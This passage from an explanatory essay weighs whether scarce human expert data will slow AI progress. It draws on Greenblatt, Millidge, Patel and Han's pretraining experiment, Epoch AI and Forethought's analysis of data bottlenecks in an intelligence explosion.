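| Elasticity of substitution between data and compute | Loss if compute costs 20 times as much as data | Loss if compute costs 10 times as much |
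|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 45% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

Greenblatt's estimate fits the top row, and Patel's oil comparison belongs near the bottom. Nobody appears to have measured this elasticity. Counting researchers as well as compute would make data a smaller share and reduce the losses in the first two rows.

Greenblatt's second reason is that models now do much of the work of making data. He says RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use huge amounts of AI labour to build it. This change came faster than he once expected from models working mostly alone. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guessed that models were about three years away from making good environments with only suggestions from people. Even then, it expected that better methods might improve environments more than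 extra spending would.

Greenblatt's third reason is that skills transfer. He says Anthropic doesn't seem to employ many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. These examples favour his case because a program can check many mathematical answers and attempts to break into computers, and R1-Zero had already shown that a model can learn from such checks without worked solutions. Greenblatt adds that models have also improved a lot at tasks that are hard to check, such as writing essays. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how many essays experts have written or marked for the laboratories.

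Only the spending rests on figures, and those are estimates from press reports and suppliers' statements. The 25%, the importance of AI labour and the amount of transfer are Greenblatt's judgement. He has proposed a test that would help, in which one team would post-train a model with the best current methods, internet text and very few experts, and another would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. Greenblatt expects the first team to do quite well. But he notes that a strong model would help build the training, so the test might not show whether the method can produce a model better than the one that helped.

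### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning anything that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, including better training data. Counting data this way may not have mattered much on ImageNet, because most contestants trained on the same images. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as more compute, and that they mostly saved compute rather than data.

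Human expertise may still limit progress in language models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the recent gains come from data chosen to resemble the tasks developers care about. His main example is Qwen3, which is far better than Llama 2 although the two have nearly the same architecture and training method. He compares paying experts for their reasoning to building the expert systems of an earlier era, in which programmers wrote experts' rules into software. The effort this takes led him to expect human-level AI somewhat later than he had before. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He suggests testing the claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

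Readers raised several objections in a discussion of the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. One accepted the claim but thought that data progress "still counts", since companies can go on making better data after they have used up the web. Another said that companies find valuable skills that models lack, build data for those skills and train on it. This reader thought the process might automate most jobs within about a decade even if models never learn as efficiently as people, especially as models take over some of the work of making data. The same reader wanted to know what it would cost to do for every major job what developers have done for coding, but nobody in the discussion had a figure.

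The readers also argued over experiments that seemed to show that data had contributed almost nothing to progress. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over 11 years, and the experiments traced 6,930-fold of this to specific changes in models and training. That would leave a factor of about three at most for data. But the researchers had measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, while better data mainly improves performance on useful tasks. One of the researchers wrote that the experiments could not settle how much data had contributed.

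Comparisons of finished models are hard to interpret because too many things change at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost of training to that level fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 to $73. The essay's author, who says he is not an expert, guesses that this combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. In a follow-up, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute of two later open models to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning, and attributed this to better methods. The essay's author replied that Gopher had also trained on about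 20 times as much text from books. Neither could rule out the other's explanation.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, ran roughly the experiment that Millidge had suggested. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained models from scratch on many combinations of design and text, using a published model design and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the 2025 design reduced it 3.7-fold.

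Multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from design gives 44-fold, but the two improvements together saved much less. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the savings must overlap. If both separate figures start from the 2019 baseline, data contributed between 4-fold and 12-fold and design between 1.25-fold and 3.7-fold, depending on which change comes first, with data contributing more in either order.

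This result supports Millidge's point about data, but it does not show that progress depended on experts, so Patel's point about them remains open. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and the newer ones were better because researchers had learned to filter it, for example by training a program to predict which pages would help. Greenblatt had said beforehand that he would count such filtering as research, since a team with enough GPUs can try filters without hiring experts, and automated researchers could do the same. Patel and Han tested no expert-written or synthetic data.

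The experiment's small scale is a further difficulty. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest runs. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good text. They also note that much work on model design aimed to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that cannot appear in small ones.

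Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason why small experiments can mislead. In experiments it discusses, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network grew with scale, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer once and then only bought more chips would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, suspects that better data accounts for most recent software progress and that such scale effects also matter, but he isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers. He guesses that software progress as a whole reduces the compute needed tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

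### Learning beyond what people know

In the past, developers could still get better data from people, but this source is limited because experts can't demonstrate what no expert can do. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the next generation of AI systems to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their view that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit".

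AlphaGo Zero, which Silver led, is the obvious precedent for progress without human expertise, but few useful tasks are as easy to simulate and score as Go. In a 2025 essay, Patel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from current practice. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job, laboratories would have no reason to pay for environments that teach them Excel or a web browser. He also considered a simpler reason laboratories might pay for them, which is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

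### Forethought's three kinds of shortage

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the effect of a shortage of human data once AI systems carry out AI research themselves. It uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI research that keeps accelerating inside a data centre with few new chips. It distinguishes three things that could run short.

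- Quantity is more data of a kind the developer already has, such as further coding tasks of the same difficulty. Forethought doesn't expect this to matter much, because software progress consists of getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.
- Quality is data that shows the same skills at a higher level. Filtering the web and hiring better experts can only raise quality to the level of the best people. Above that, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for longer, and this takes scarce compute.
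- Coverage is data on skills that are missing altogether, such as the steps of building a financial model when the existing data contain only finished ones.

Training data coverage could become a problem if AI systems invent new methods. Transformers are well covered because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement, the only text about it will be the system's own report. Models that need many examples to learn something could then be worse at research on the new method than on the old one. The system could write the missing tutorials itself, but that would take compute, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

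It also says that data shortages could plausibly delay the start of the process, because few records show how good researchers decide which experiment to run. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, puts more weight on this. He told the news site Transformer that AI systems need such data to master the research process in the first place (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

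### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought concludes that these shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. This depends on the loss of human data making every later step harder by about the same factor. For example, if the first improvement would otherwise take 12 months and each later one 20% less time than the last, multiplying all these times by the same factor would lengthen every step, but each would still take 20% less time than the one before.

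| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| The handicap starts at 1.5 and grows by 30% a step | 18 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 20.2 |

In the second row the steps still get shorter, as Forethought says. In the third row they get longer, because 0.8 × 1.3 is more than 1. With these numbers, progress stops accelerating if the handicap grows by more than 25% a step.

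A slowdown factor of 1.5 seems a reasonable starting point. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounts for about two-thirds of the yearly gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same held for the largest models and data improved half as fast above the human level, overall efficiency would improve a third more slowly, and each step would take 1.5 times as long.

The handicap could grow. The first method AI invents will probably share many ideas with methods people have written about, but the fifth may share very few. Human experts can still check work slightly better than their own, but they will help less at each step. On the other hand, learning methods that need fewer examples would reduce the handicap, and Forethought expects AI researchers to work on them. It also points out that developers have already come close to the quality of the best experts in many areas. If progress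 in those areas hasn't slowed, the handicap may be small to begin with. None of this establishes how the handicap changes from one step to the next, so treating it as equal at every step is an assumption.

Some delays would also add a fixed amount of time to each step instead of multiplying the time it takes. If every step required three months of trials with real customers or laboratory equipment, no step could take less than three months, however clever the researchers became. Robots are the clearest case, since they practise in real time. Forethought expects AI research itself to be mostly free of such delays, because the models can test it inside the data centre.

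Forethought says a bigger threat to its conclusion is that some algorithmic improvements work only with more training compute, as was partly true of the switch to Transformers. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of progress, it says, this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. It classifies this as a shortage of compute. Ho's article reports that estimates of the returns to software research lie on both sides of the threshold for an explosion even before accounting for this effect, so halving them could easily determine whether an explosion happens.

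### Data for the rest of the economy

An AI system that was excellent at AI research would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought expects that it would have found a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the system would have over 300 years of experience in every job. Forethought cites AlphaZero, whose learning method carried over from one game to another although the trained networks did not.

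Companies might refuse to hand over the recordings, because a model trained on them could help their competitors. Forethought thinks most would agree to have a private copy of the model trained on their data. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Staff who expect to be replaced may be less willing to be recorded, as Meta found when it recorded its employees' keystrokes.

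Many tasks also differ from one workplace to the next. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to collect new examples for every laboratory and every small task, whereas a new employee can learn from a few corrections.
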